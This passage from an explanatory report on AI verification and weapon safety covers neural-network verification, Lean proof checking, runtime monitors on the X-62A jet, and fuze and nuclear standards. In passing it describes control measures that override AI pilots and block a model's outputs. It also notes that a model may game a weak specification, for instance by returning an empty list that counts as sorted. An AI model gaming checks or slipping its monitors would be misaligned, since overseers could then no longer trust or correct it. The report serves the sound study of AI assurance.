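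The results show the value of splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, uses the same kind of straight-line bounds as the winner but never splits, and it proved only 544 properties. The runner-up, Vibecheck, decided 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so AI can already do much of the work of building a competitive verifier.

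The smallest networks had a few hundred adjustable numbers, and the largest, an image classifier called VGG16, had 138 million. The VGG16 problems involved changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image, and tools had an average of 20 minutes for each. Other problems concerned power grids, malware detection and the remaining life of aircraft parts. The problem closest to target recognition used a simplified object detector for pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. The verifier had to prove that at least one of the detector's boxes would still identify the same object after any small change to the picture.

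Large networks are hard to verify partly because of the memory required. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out that the standard programs must keep all the weights and bounds on one graphics processor. Dividing both between two processors halved peak memory, but it loosened the bounds by more than 700 on a deep network and hardly at all on a shallow one. Dividing only the weights cut peak memory by 34% to 39% without changing the bounds.

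Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this tends to make it less accurate. One set of competition problems came from image classifiers trained in this way. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, a network trained to resist changes of 2 brightness steps labelled 84% of test pictures correctly. For 66% of the pictures, the label was correct and the verifier could prove that no such change would alter it. For a network of the same design trained to resist changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57% and 35%. Even with these networks, α,β-CROWN failed to finish about 5% of 60,000 proofs within 1,000 seconds each.

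Verifiers are programs too, and they have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted the results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and found 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. They could detect a false proof only if another tool found a counterexample or the problem's author had built in a known answer. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds numbers, so a property that holds only by a tiny margin in the mathematics may fail on the machine. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output a proof that a separate program can check.

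### How far transformers have been covered

Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than the networks described so far. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each word influences the processing of the others. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and simple bounds on such products quickly become loose.

In the competition, one set of problems contained only transformers that classify images. They had two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, and they classified only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. The proofs covered changes of a single brightness step. A language problem, safeNLP, used sentences such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units then uses them to sort the sentences into two classes.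 The verifier proves that this small network gives the right class for every point in a box around the numbers for known paraphrases. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verification to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters. They tightened the bounds by using the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose three words have weights between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.5, and between 0.1 and 0.3. Those ranges alone don't show that the first word always has the largest weight, since the first two could both be 0.5. But because the total is 1, the second weight can't exceed 1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the first is always the largest.

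The researchers considered slight changes to the lists of numbers into which GPT-2 converts its tokens, not changes to the wording of its input. Each change was at most 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the only real text in each set of altered inputs is the original. For a much smaller model, they also used sets built from five paraphrases of a sentence. Beyond the first layer, they estimated one source of error by sampling and multiplied the estimate by a safety factor, so those results are not complete proofs. A search of 450 cases found no counterexample. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, the method took about 45 minutes per sample and certified 41% of cases, although a search for counterexamples suggested that the property might hold in as many as 91%.

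Work on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, has relied even more on measurement. *BlockCert* (2025) includes a computer-checked theorem that combines error bounds for the parts of a model into a bound for the whole. But the theorem requires a limit on how much each part can amplify a change in its input, and the paper assumes this limit for real models. It also takes the error bounds from a selection of test prompts and disclaims any formal guarantee for all inputs. TinyLlama is far smaller than GPT-4, released in 2023, which Mohsin and colleagues put at over a trillion weights. Verification has covered useful properties of small networks and very limited properties of early language models, but nothing close to the truth of a modern chatbot's answers.

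### A correct proof about a wrong label

Faster computers and better algorithms will allow proofs about larger networks, but researchers will still have to decide what to prove. The property they study most, local robustness, requires the network to give the same label to every picture within a small distance of a given one. A program can check this because it is a condition on numbers, but the condition contains no description of a truck or a tank. If a network mislabels a photograph of a truck as a tank, a verifier may still be able to prove correctly that the network labels all nearby pictures as tanks.

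Researchers avoid this in experiments by starting from pictures that people have already labelled. On a battlefield, the network's job is to label new pictures that nobody has labelled. A proof about a labelled photograph helps only if the new picture lies within the stated distance of it, and those distances are tiny. In one set of competition problems, the proofs covered camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns of about 1/4,000 of a degree, much less than a drone's camera moves between two frames.

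Distribution shift remains a problem for the same reason. One of the competition's traffic-sign networks labelled 96% of German test signs correctly but 82% of Chinese ones, even though the comparison included only sign types found in both countries. Proofs about small changes to the German photographs would not have revealed this drop.

"This vehicle is a military objective" is harder still, because its truth depends on what the vehicle is used for and what destroying it would achieve at the time, rather than on what the picture shows. Suppose that two trucks look identical to the camera, but one carries ammunition and the other carries medicine to a hospital. The network receives the same input and gives the same output for both, so it is wrong about one of them whatever its weights are. Designers could add intelligence reports to the input, but a proof would then have to assume that the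 reports are true.

Even a specification about simple physical quantities can be wrong. One of the ACAS Xu properties was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and slower. The verifier found violations in 35 networks. Katz and colleagues later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the specification was wrong. Their proofs also did not show that an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision, which depends on how both aircraft move. They left that for future work.

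### Whether undecidability rules out verification

Some authors cite Rice's theorem, published in 1953, to argue that nobody can verify advanced AI even in principle. The theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others don't. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which can be simplified as follows. Suppose an algorithm could always decide whether a program ever prints "fire". For any program *M*, we could write a new program that runs *M* with any "fire" output removed, then prints "fire" if *M* finishes. The new program prints "fire" exactly when *M* finishes, so the algorithm could decide whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can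 do this.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) concludes that no procedure can decide for every AI model whether its outputs satisfy a given requirement. The theorem does apply to some neural networks. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves a version for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, when the sequences can be any length.

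But the theorem rules out only a procedure that works for every program. Someone may still be able to prove a property of one particular program, and engineers can choose a design that makes the proof easier. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which is pessimistic about verification, accepts that such results describe the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

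A network with fixed weights and a limited input is also finite. If a model reads 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, it has about 10⁹⁰ possible inputs. A program could in principle run the model on each one and check whether every output has the required property. A ReLU network whose inputs can be any numbers in a range still has at most 2ⁿ cases to check, where *n* is the number of units. Whether the property always holds is therefore decidable for both kinds of network, but checking every case takes far too long.

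Undecidability matters when a system can run for ever and store unlimited information, as an idealised agent might. Limiting the system's steps and memory makes the question decidable. Melo and colleagues recommend designs that are guaranteed to stop, and argue that developers should build alignment into the design instead of checking for it afterwards. Rice's theorem is therefore a weak argument against verifying the network in a particular weapon. The resources a proof requires and the lack of an adequate specification are much better arguments.

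### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to address part of the specification problem by including the outside world in the proof. Their programme, which they named "guaranteed safe AI" in 2024, relates a system's outputs to their consequences, whereas ordinary network verification relates inputs to outputs. It requires a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or bounds the probability of a violation.

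If the specification is that a drone stays inside a region, the world model would include the equations of flight, the range of possible winds and the errors of the position sensor. The verifier would have to show that no wind in the range can carry the drone outside. The 2026 competition included a small problem of this kind, about the stability of a neural controller for a four-rotor drone. Its world model was a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's motion in two dimensions. The proof therefore applies to the real drone only to the extent that the imitation is accurate.

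The paper ranks world models from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where the guarantee holds in every possible world and so needs no model. A simulator learned by a neural network that nobody can inspect is at level 1. Models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models formally derived from the laws of physics are at level 4. A similar scale for specifications runs from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Handwritten specifications for limited, tractable properties are at level 3.

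Human behaviour is difficult to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model list everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do. The verifier must then prove that the specification holds for each possibility. This approach also suits an enemy, whose choices have no known probabilities. But the longer the list, the less a system can guarantee. If the enemy may jam the drone's navigation or damage a rotor, there may be no controller that is certain to keep the drone inside the region.

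Critics may object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weaker guarantee. They add that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Both points are sound, though an explicit assumption can still be false. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing for weapons. A drone can kill the wrong person without a complicated plan, and an AI system may act on an accurate model of the world that no human can inspect or use in a proof.

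Another objection is that general theories don't supply every fact a guarantee needs. The paper accepts that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on the details of human cells. Similarly, no general theory can show whether a truck carries ammunition. Someone has to observe it, and the guarantee is no more reliable than that observation.

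The verifier is the most developed of the three components. Dalrymple and colleagues expected progress in AI to make proofs easier to produce, and Vibecheck's second place supports that expectation. World models and specifications of open-ended tasks have advanced less. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, funds research on the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on formal verification, the underlying mathematics and how institutions could adopt the results. In October 2026 ARIA still listed the programme as open.

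The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows a proof that each output meets the specification instead of a proof about the network. The network can then be of any size.

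## Checking outputs and limiting actions instead

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The mathematician Pierre de Fermat believed that 4,294,967,297 was prime, and nobody found its factors until Leonhard Euler did in 1732. Anyone who gets the factors 641 and 6,700,417 from a language model can check them by multiplying them on a calculator, without trusting the model. Safety engineers apply the same idea when they use a small program to check a model's outputs before they take effect. If that program is correct, it blocks the model's errors, although rejecting outputs causes delays.

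### How Lean rejects a false step

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that code was correct, and mathematicians adopted it later. One of them, Peter Scholze, wanted to be sure that a difficult proof of his own was right.

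The part of Lean that has to be trustworthy is its kernel, a small program that compares every step of a proof with fixed rules of logic. Suppose a model has to prove that the square of an even number is even. A correct proof, written informally, has three steps:

1. If *n* is even, then *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*.
2. Therefore *n*² = 4*k*².
3. Since 4*k*² = 2 × 2*k*², and 2*k*² is a whole number, *n*² is even.

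Suppose the model writes *n*² = 2*k*² in the second step. A tired reader might miss the error, especially as the conclusion is still true. But no rule turns (2*k*)² into 2*k*², so the kernel rejects the proof, however confidently it is worded. If the model cites a theorem that doesn't exist, Lean looks up the name and finds nothing. If the theorem exists but applies only to positive numbers, the model must also prove that *k* is positive.

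The model can make any number of attempts. If a check misses one wrong answer in 1,000, a model that submits 1,000 wrong answers has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. A correct kernel accepts no wrong proofs, so a proof it accepts on the thousandth attempt is as reliable as one it accepts on the first.

Lean's proof checking has some loopholes. Authors can mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry" and add axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. Both appear in the list of axioms that Lean prints on request. An author could also prove a different theorem from the one claimed. Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean packages, describes a safeguard against this for a proof about a geometry problem of Paul Erdős. A short separate file states the theorem using only definitions from Lean's standard mathematics library. A program called Comparator then confirms that the long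 proof establishes exactly that statement from three standard axioms, and rechecks the proof with the kernel. A bug in the kernel could still let a false proof through, but the kernel is far smaller than any language model, and people can read it.

### A proof from 10,000 agents

In September 2026 OpenAI used Lean to check an answer to one of the best-known problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, in which speeds grow without limit within a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents proved that it could. The agents took 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

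Many of those messages may have contained mistakes, but that doesn't matter because the kernel checks only the finished proof. OpenAI published the Lean files, so anyone can repeat the check instead of trusting the company about the mathematics, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out. Quanta Magazine reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

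People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. The technology company noze made this point in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), about an earlier set of OpenAI proofs. In the Navier–Stokes case, the theorem concerns a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force. If the formal statement had not required the force to be smooth, someone could have proved the theorem by using an infinite force to produce an infinite speed. Lean would have accepted that proof, although the theorem would have been almost worthless.

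The theorem also applies to the equations rather than to real water. A real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so the equations stop describing it at a singularity. Only experiments can show how well they describe it elsewhere.

### A helicopter that hackers could not take over

Programmers can prove theorems about code in much the same way if they have a specification. The best-known military example comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2013 it had professional hackers attack the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. Boeing's engineers were confident it was immune to such attacks, according to *HACMS*, DARPA's account of its programme on high-assurance military software. The hackers soon reached the flight-control computer. They could have crashed the helicopter or flown it anywhere, as engineers from the programme recall in *Formally Verified Software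 in the Real World*.

The engineers rebuilt the software of the helicopter's mission computer on seL4, a microkernel with about 10,000 lines of code. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, and it controls what every other program may do. The developers of seL4 proved that its code does only what its specification allows, and that no program running on it can change data outside its permissions. A hostile program can therefore damage its own compartment but can't break into another. The camera software ran on an ordinary version of Linux, which the engineers expected to have security holes, so they put it in its own compartment, separate from the code that communicates with the ground station and the flight computer.

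Researchers on the programme also proved memory safety, which means that a program never reads or writes memory it has no right to use. Many attacks depend on such access. According to Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale*, they also proved that the system was protected against messages that were malformed or lacked valid authentication.

The hackers then spent six weeks attacking the new version and failed. The engineers next gave them full control of the camera compartment, along with all the code and documentation, but the hackers could not break out of it. In February 2017 the team repeated the attack in flight over Arizona, using rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick. DARPA and the engineers agree that the attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight. DARPA writes that two test pilots were at the controls, but the engineers write that the helicopter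 flew itself and that the safety pilot touched nothing.

Better hackers might have succeeded where these attacks failed. The proof shows that the compartments hold against every program that could run inside them, but it doesn't cover the whole helicopter. The network software was ordinary C code, and the engineers argued informally from the theorems to the security of the complete system. They also assumed that the encryption was sound and left radio jamming out of the analysis. A hijacked camera could still send false data to the mission software, which checked the data it received, but a theorem about compartments can't show that a picture is genuine.

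DARPA has since applied the approach to satellites and self-driving trucks. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported a first integration of seL4 with aircraft mission software that includes modules for autonomous behaviour.

### When AI writes the code and the proof

Proofs about software used to require more expert labour than most projects had. Language models now do much of this work. De Moura describes asking Claude Code to prove that there are infinitely many primes, giving it only a definition and the statement of the theorem. It later produced a complete proof, which anyone can check in Lean without the AI.

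For programs, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues ran a larger test in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025). They gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for code to meet each one, with a proof that it did. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, on 44% in a version of Rust, and on 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the figures aren't a fair comparison of the languages, and newer models have made them out of date.

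A success rate of 27% means that in the other 73% of cases the checker rejects the model's program and the user gets nothing. The model's unreliability therefore reduces how often the method works but doesn't weaken the guarantee on accepted programs. With ordinary AI-written code, by contrast, the user always gets a program but doesn't know whether it is correct.

As in mathematics, the specification can be wrong. Suppose it requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a model that looks for the easiest proof may well produce such a program. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. This omission is easy to notice for sorting, but an error in the specification of a flight controller could be much harder to spot.

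### A safety system for unproven pilots

A learned controller is harder to specify than a sorting program. Engineers can't write down the right response to every moment of a dogfight, but they can set limits such as a minimum altitude. Runtime assurance therefore lets the learned controller fly while a simpler system monitors the aircraft and takes over when the aircraft approaches a limit.

The US Air Force has done this with the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 at its Test Pilot School. In December 2022 AI agents flew it on 12 test flights, and in 2023 they fought mock dogfights against human pilots in other F-16s. At times the aircraft were 2,000 feet apart at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The agents in the dogfights were neural networks that had learned in simulation by trial and error. Unlike language models, they produced flight commands rather than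 text, but a system that checks only the aircraft's motion can supervise either.

The X-62A's protection system dates from the late 1990s. The Air Current reports that it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft gets too close to one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, says this is disconcerting because things "still look like they're going bad initially" before they improve. The limits are tighter than those of an ordinary F-16, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover, according to a safety analysis of a planned flight test, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022).

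This system let engineers change the agents quickly. An official told Edwards Air Force Base that they could update an agent and fly it again within hours without raising new questions about airworthiness. The engineers changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights.

The public record of interventions is encouraging but incomplete. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, said that the pilots never had to take control from the AI during the flights leading up to the dogfights (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*). DARPA also said that the human pilot never used the safety switch during the dogfights (The Washington Times, 2024). These statements cover only interventions by pilots, so they do not rule out automatic safety trips. In a later series of flights, in which agents dodged simulated missiles,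 the crew was to take over if an agent exceeded its safety parameters (Aerospace America).

The team had no proof that the agents themselves would follow their safety rules. According to a Pentagon summary quoted by DefenseScoop (2024), the team trained and tested them to do so "in advance of formal verification methods". Some of the rules concerned combat, such as keeping a clear avenue of fire.

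### One cycle of a provable limit

Newer systems replace the abrupt handover with a gradual one and come with a mathematical proof. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe one called Guardrails, which they tested on the X-62A. Suppose the jet is flying at 200 metres per second straight towards a boundary it must not cross. In simplified form, each cycle has four steps:

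1. The pilot, human or AI, issues a command, such as "straight ahead".
2. Guardrails calculates what would happen if the jet began its backup manoeuvre now. This is a level turn through 180 degrees. With the wings banked at 60 degrees, the turn has a radius of *V*²/(*g* tan 60°), which is 200²/(9.8 × 1.73), or about 2.4 kilometres. If the jet is 5 kilometres from the boundary, the turn leaves a margin of 2.6 kilometres.
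3. Guardrails converts the margin *h* into a weight λ = e^(−β*h*), where β sets how early it intervenes. It sends the aircraft a mixture of (1 − λ) parts of the pilot's command and λ parts of the backup command.
4. It repeats the calculation with the next sensor readings.

If β is 2 and *h* is in kilometres, the backup's weight is about 0.5% at a margin of 2.6 kilometres, 50% at 0.35 kilometres and 100% at zero. At zero margin, the jet is still 2.4 kilometres from the boundary, just enough to complete the turn. When it turns away, the margin grows and the pilot regains control.

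The same reasoning proves that the jet stays within its limits. While the margin is zero or more, the backup manoeuvre would keep the jet within them. When the margin reaches zero, the jet flies that manoeuvre, so the margin cannot become negative. The proof needs almost no assumptions about the pilot, who may even be trying to cross the boundary. It therefore works for a neural network of any size, whereas proofs about the network itself are limited by scale.

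In September 2024 a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, the load that a pilot feels in a tight turn. The team counted all 14 tests as successes. The jet stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet, though it bounced up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit. The g-force exceeded its limit of 4 by a fraction of a g. Guardrails had limited the commanded g-force correctly, but the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the equations assumed, so the proof did not hold exactly for it. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin or using a better model of the aircraft.

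Fourteen tests without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 19%, according to the exact formula behind the 3/*n* rule. So nearly all the reason to trust the system has to come from the proof and the accuracy of its equations. The tests also used a human pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related system with a neural network at the controls, but in a simulation of the X-62A.

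In April 2026, AI agents flying the X-62 VISTA used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The school also tested improved rules to keep agents within limits set by users (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). By July, agents were also flying a standard F-16 fitted with a switch that returns control to the pilot. In its announcement, DARPA (2026) quoted programme manager James Valpiani as saying that "many hard questions remain" about the trustworthiness of combat AI.

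Flight limits don't address some of those questions. Runtime assurance can keep a jet from hitting the ground, but the jet may still intercept the wrong aircraft. Runtime assurance also needs a fallback that is safe in every situation. A jet near a boundary can make a level turn. A weapon can hold fire, which usually protects bystanders but may not protect a ship under missile attack.

### Retrieval and source checks

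The usual way to check a factual claim is to look it up. Retrieval, such as web search, adds documents to the model's input. The model can cite these documents, and software or people can compare its answer with them.

Retrieval helps, but errors remain common enough to matter. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) put about 200 legal questions to commercial research tools that draw on databases of real cases. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, depending on the product, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. The count included answers that cited a real source for a claim it did not support. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists grade about 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found major accuracy problems in 20% of the answers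 and serious problems with sources in 31%. Newer models probably do better, but the causes of these errors remain.

A program can detect some citation errors with certainty. It can look up whether a cited case exists, as described earlier, and check whether a quoted sentence appears word for word in the text. Checking whether a passage supports a paraphrased claim requires judging meaning, and the program that does this is usually another language model, which may share the first one's errors. Even a perfect comparison with the source cannot show whether the source is right. A court judgment may be genuine and accurately quoted but have since been overruled, and in wartime an enemy may plant false documents for the search to find.

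Retrieval therefore lowers the error rate but does not rule errors out, and the lower rate is still measured by testing, with all the limits of testing. The system can abstain when the search does not find the answer, but the model must detect that the retrieved documents do not contain it.

### Where proof stops

A valid proof guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true. Suppose a model gives Lean two premises, that everyone in a certain building is a soldier and that Karim is in the building, and then proves that Karim is a soldier. Lean accepts the proof because it is valid, but the conclusion may be false if the model invented the first premise. The list of axioms used in the proof will include this premise, which helps a reviewer, but Lean cannot check whether the premise is true.

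The guarantees in this section work because the checker has all the information it needs. The steps of a proof are in the file, and a memory error is a property of the program. Altitude and position have to be measured, but instruments do this continuously, and engineers can test the instruments against known values. Guarantees about altitude and position still depend on accurate readings. If an enemy sends false navigation signals, a jet can cross a boundary while its software calculates that it is well inside.

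No instrument measures who is in a building. A program could check the model's claim against a complete and trustworthy register of the occupants, and the result would be as reliable as the register, but usually no such register exists. A camera may show people entering, but not the family that was already in the basement. The claim that no civilians are inside is especially hard to support, because an observer who sees none may have missed them. Asking a second model, searching more documents or having a person review the claim can make an error less likely, but none of these provides a complete record of who is inside.

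The wording of a specification therefore determines what engineers can prove. "The weapon never strikes within 500 metres of the coordinates on this list" is a condition on numbers, so they could prove that software enforces it, given accurate navigation and a weapon that lands where it is aimed. But software that meets this specification can still violate "The weapon never strikes a hospital" if doctors moved their patients into a school last night and nobody has updated the list.

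## What weapon safety standards and the law of war require

Armies already set numerical limits on some weapon failures, such as how often a shell may explode in its crate. These limits cover only weapons that go off when nobody has fired them. The law of war and each country's own policy cover strikes on places such as hospitals.

### The one-in-a-million fuze

A fuze is the part of a munition that sets off the main explosive. It contains a small, sensitive charge, and in many designs a metal barrier keeps an accidental explosion of that charge from reaching the main explosive. Arming the fuze moves the barrier out of the way. The current American fuze standard is *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017). According to the scope of an earlier edition, *MIL-STD-1316E*, the standard covers shells, bombs and missiles but not nuclear weapons or hand grenades. The US Army's safety board reviews new fuzes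 against both the American standard and its NATO counterpart, STANAG 4187.

The American standard sets these limits on failures of the fuze's safety system:

| Stage | Arms too early | Explodes too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before reaching a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | as low as practical |

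Showing a rate of one in a million directly would take about three million tests, by the 3/*n* rule. Designers avoid this by fitting at least two independent locks, each of which can prevent arming by itself. In a typical artillery shell, the acceleration of firing releases one lock and the spin from the barrel releases the other. A shell dropped on a concrete floor gets a jolt but doesn't spin, so the second lock stays closed. If each lock wrongly opens once in 1,000 times, both wrongly open once in a million. Supporting the figure for each lock takes about 3,000 trials, or 6,000 in total.

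This saving requires the locks to be independent, because a common cause could open both far more often than once in a million. The standard therefore requires that the safety system not be vulnerable to common-mode failures, and that no single failure can arm the fuze before the arming sequence begins. Reviewers check this with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the accident and works back to its causes. They multiply the probabilities of independent failures that must all happen to cause the accident, and add the probabilities of rare failures that could each cause it alone. Some of these numbers come from handbooks on electronic parts and others from cautious engineering judgement, so the final figure is partly an estimate.

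*MIL-STD-1316E* defines "armed" statistically. A fuze with a barrier is armed once the barrier's position lets the explosion through at a rate of 0.5% or more, at 95% confidence. About 600 trials in which nothing got through would show that the rate for a given position was below 0.5%.

A fuze must also sense the launch directly. A report of acceleration from the missile's guidance computer does not count, because a software error could produce the same report. This requirement also protects the fuze against a language model, because the model's text cannot by itself make a shell accelerate or spin. But if the model's output causes someone or something to fire the shell, the acceleration and spin are real and the locks open as designed.

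### One in a billion

Nuclear weapons have stricter limits. In March 1968 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set maximum probabilities for accidental nuclear detonation, still known as the Walske criteria. In normal storage and handling, the maximum is one in a billion over the life of a weapon. In an abnormal environment, such as a burning aircraft or a sinking submarine, it is one in a million. Philipp Bleek, who teaches nonproliferation at the Middlebury Institute, gives the same figures in Live Science's *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?*.

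Nobody can list every accident that might happen to a bomb, so engineers at the American weapons laboratories look for physical properties that hold in all of them. They use three principles:

- Isolation: a barrier keeps electrical energy away from the parts that start the detonation.
- Incompatibility: the switches through the barrier open only to a long, specific pattern of signals, which lightning or a short circuit would not plausibly produce.
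- Inoperability: a part that the detonation needs, such as a capacitor, stops working in a fire before the barrier does.

With the third principle, engineers can make a strong claim about an accident they have not foreseen. If they show that the capacitor fails at a lower temperature than the barrier, which they can measure in an oven, they don't need to know how the fire started or how hot it will get. They then combine several such protections and keep them independent, as in a fuze.

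The historical record is good but can't confirm the figures. Rowan reports in *A Perfect Record* that no nuclear warhead has ever detonated accidentally, despite a number of accidents and close calls. The United States has built roughly 70,000 warheads. If each counts as one trial, the 3/*n* rule shows only that the rate of accidental detonation over a warhead's lifetime is below about one in 23,000. Confidence in the one-in-a-billion figure therefore comes almost entirely from the design.

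A capacitor stops working at a known temperature, but no one has found a comparable condition under which a language model stops producing plausible falsehoods and abstains instead.

### Duds and misses

Armies tolerate much higher rates of other failures. In 2008 the Pentagon set a goal that by the end of 2018 no more than 1% of the bomblets in its cluster munitions should fail to explode. It dropped the deadline in 2017 because replacements were not ready. Planners also expect misses, and describe a bomb's accuracy by the radius within which half of the bombs land.

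The limit for premature arming (one in a million) is much stricter than the limit for duds (one in 100) because the two failures happen in different circumstances. A dud can only occur when someone uses the weapon, and the crew can usually fire again. It can still kill a farmer years later, which is why the Pentagon wanted a limit. A fuze can arm by accident at any time during decades of storage, near other explosives and the people who guard them. In an arsenal of a million shells, a premature arming rate of one in a million means about one such accident, while a rate of 1% would mean 10,000.

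Adding locks makes premature arming less likely but duds more likely. Suppose each lock wrongly opens once in 1,000 times and wrongly stays shut once in 100. Two locks give a premature arming rate of one in a million and a dud rate of about 2%. A third lock lowers the premature arming rate to one in a billion but raises the dud rate to about 3%. Designers accept the extra duds to prevent accidents.

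A strike on the wrong target belongs to neither group. The fuze arms when it should, the bomb lands where the operator aimed it, and people die because a person or a system selected the wrong target. The harm is as serious as that of an accidental explosion, but the fuze standard does not limit how often such strikes may happen. An AI model that selects targets could make this error often without violating the one-in-a-million rule.

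### How the Pentagon grades software

Target selection by computer is largely a software function. To assess hardware risk, the Pentagon's general system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (issued in 2012 and amended in 2023), combines the severity of an accident with its probability. According to the standard, this is not enough for software, because engineers cannot estimate a software function's failure probability from past data as they can for hardware. IEC 61508 leaves out software failure probabilities for much the same reason.

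The standard instead asks how much control the software has and how bad the worst outcome could be. Together these determine how thoroughly developers must analyse and test the software. The table gives the requirements when a failure could kill someone, with examples of what a language model might be doing:

| Control category | Example with a language model | Required work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Acts with no chance to intervene | The model's output fires the weapon | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test in depth |
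| 2. Acts, but leaves time to intervene | The model starts an attack that an independent system or an operator can stop | The same |
| 3. Issues a command that another controller must complete | The model proposes a target and an officer must approve it | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test in depth |
| 4. Provides information for decisions | The model summarises reports for the staff | Analyse requirements and architecture; test in depth |
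| 5. Has no effect on safety | The model drafts a canteen menu | None |

The examples are simplified. An officer with three seconds to approve a target may add little protection, and a model's false summary can lead to an attack even if it doesn't mention a weapon. Assigning a model to category 3 or 4 therefore assumes that people will notice its errors.

The first two categories cause the most difficulty. In ordinary flight software, an engineer can start from a requirement, such as "do not release the weapon while the aircraft is on the ground", and find the lines of code that implement it. A language model's code is fairly short, but most of the model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, so developers can inspect the code and still know very little about what the model will do. No one can point to the weights that implement "do not name a target that isn't in the reports". Formal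 verification could in principle replace inspection, but it does not yet work for models of this size.

MIL-STD-882E doesn't prohibit such a system. If developers don't complete the work for the highest grade, the standard treats the remaining risk as high, and a senior acquisition official must accept it before the system is used. This procedure identifies who is responsible for the risk but doesn't reduce it.

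Developers can instead limit the model to suggesting coordinates and let a small conventional program control the release. They can then analyse that program's code in full, but the program still cannot determine whether the suggested target is legitimate.

### Directive 3000.09

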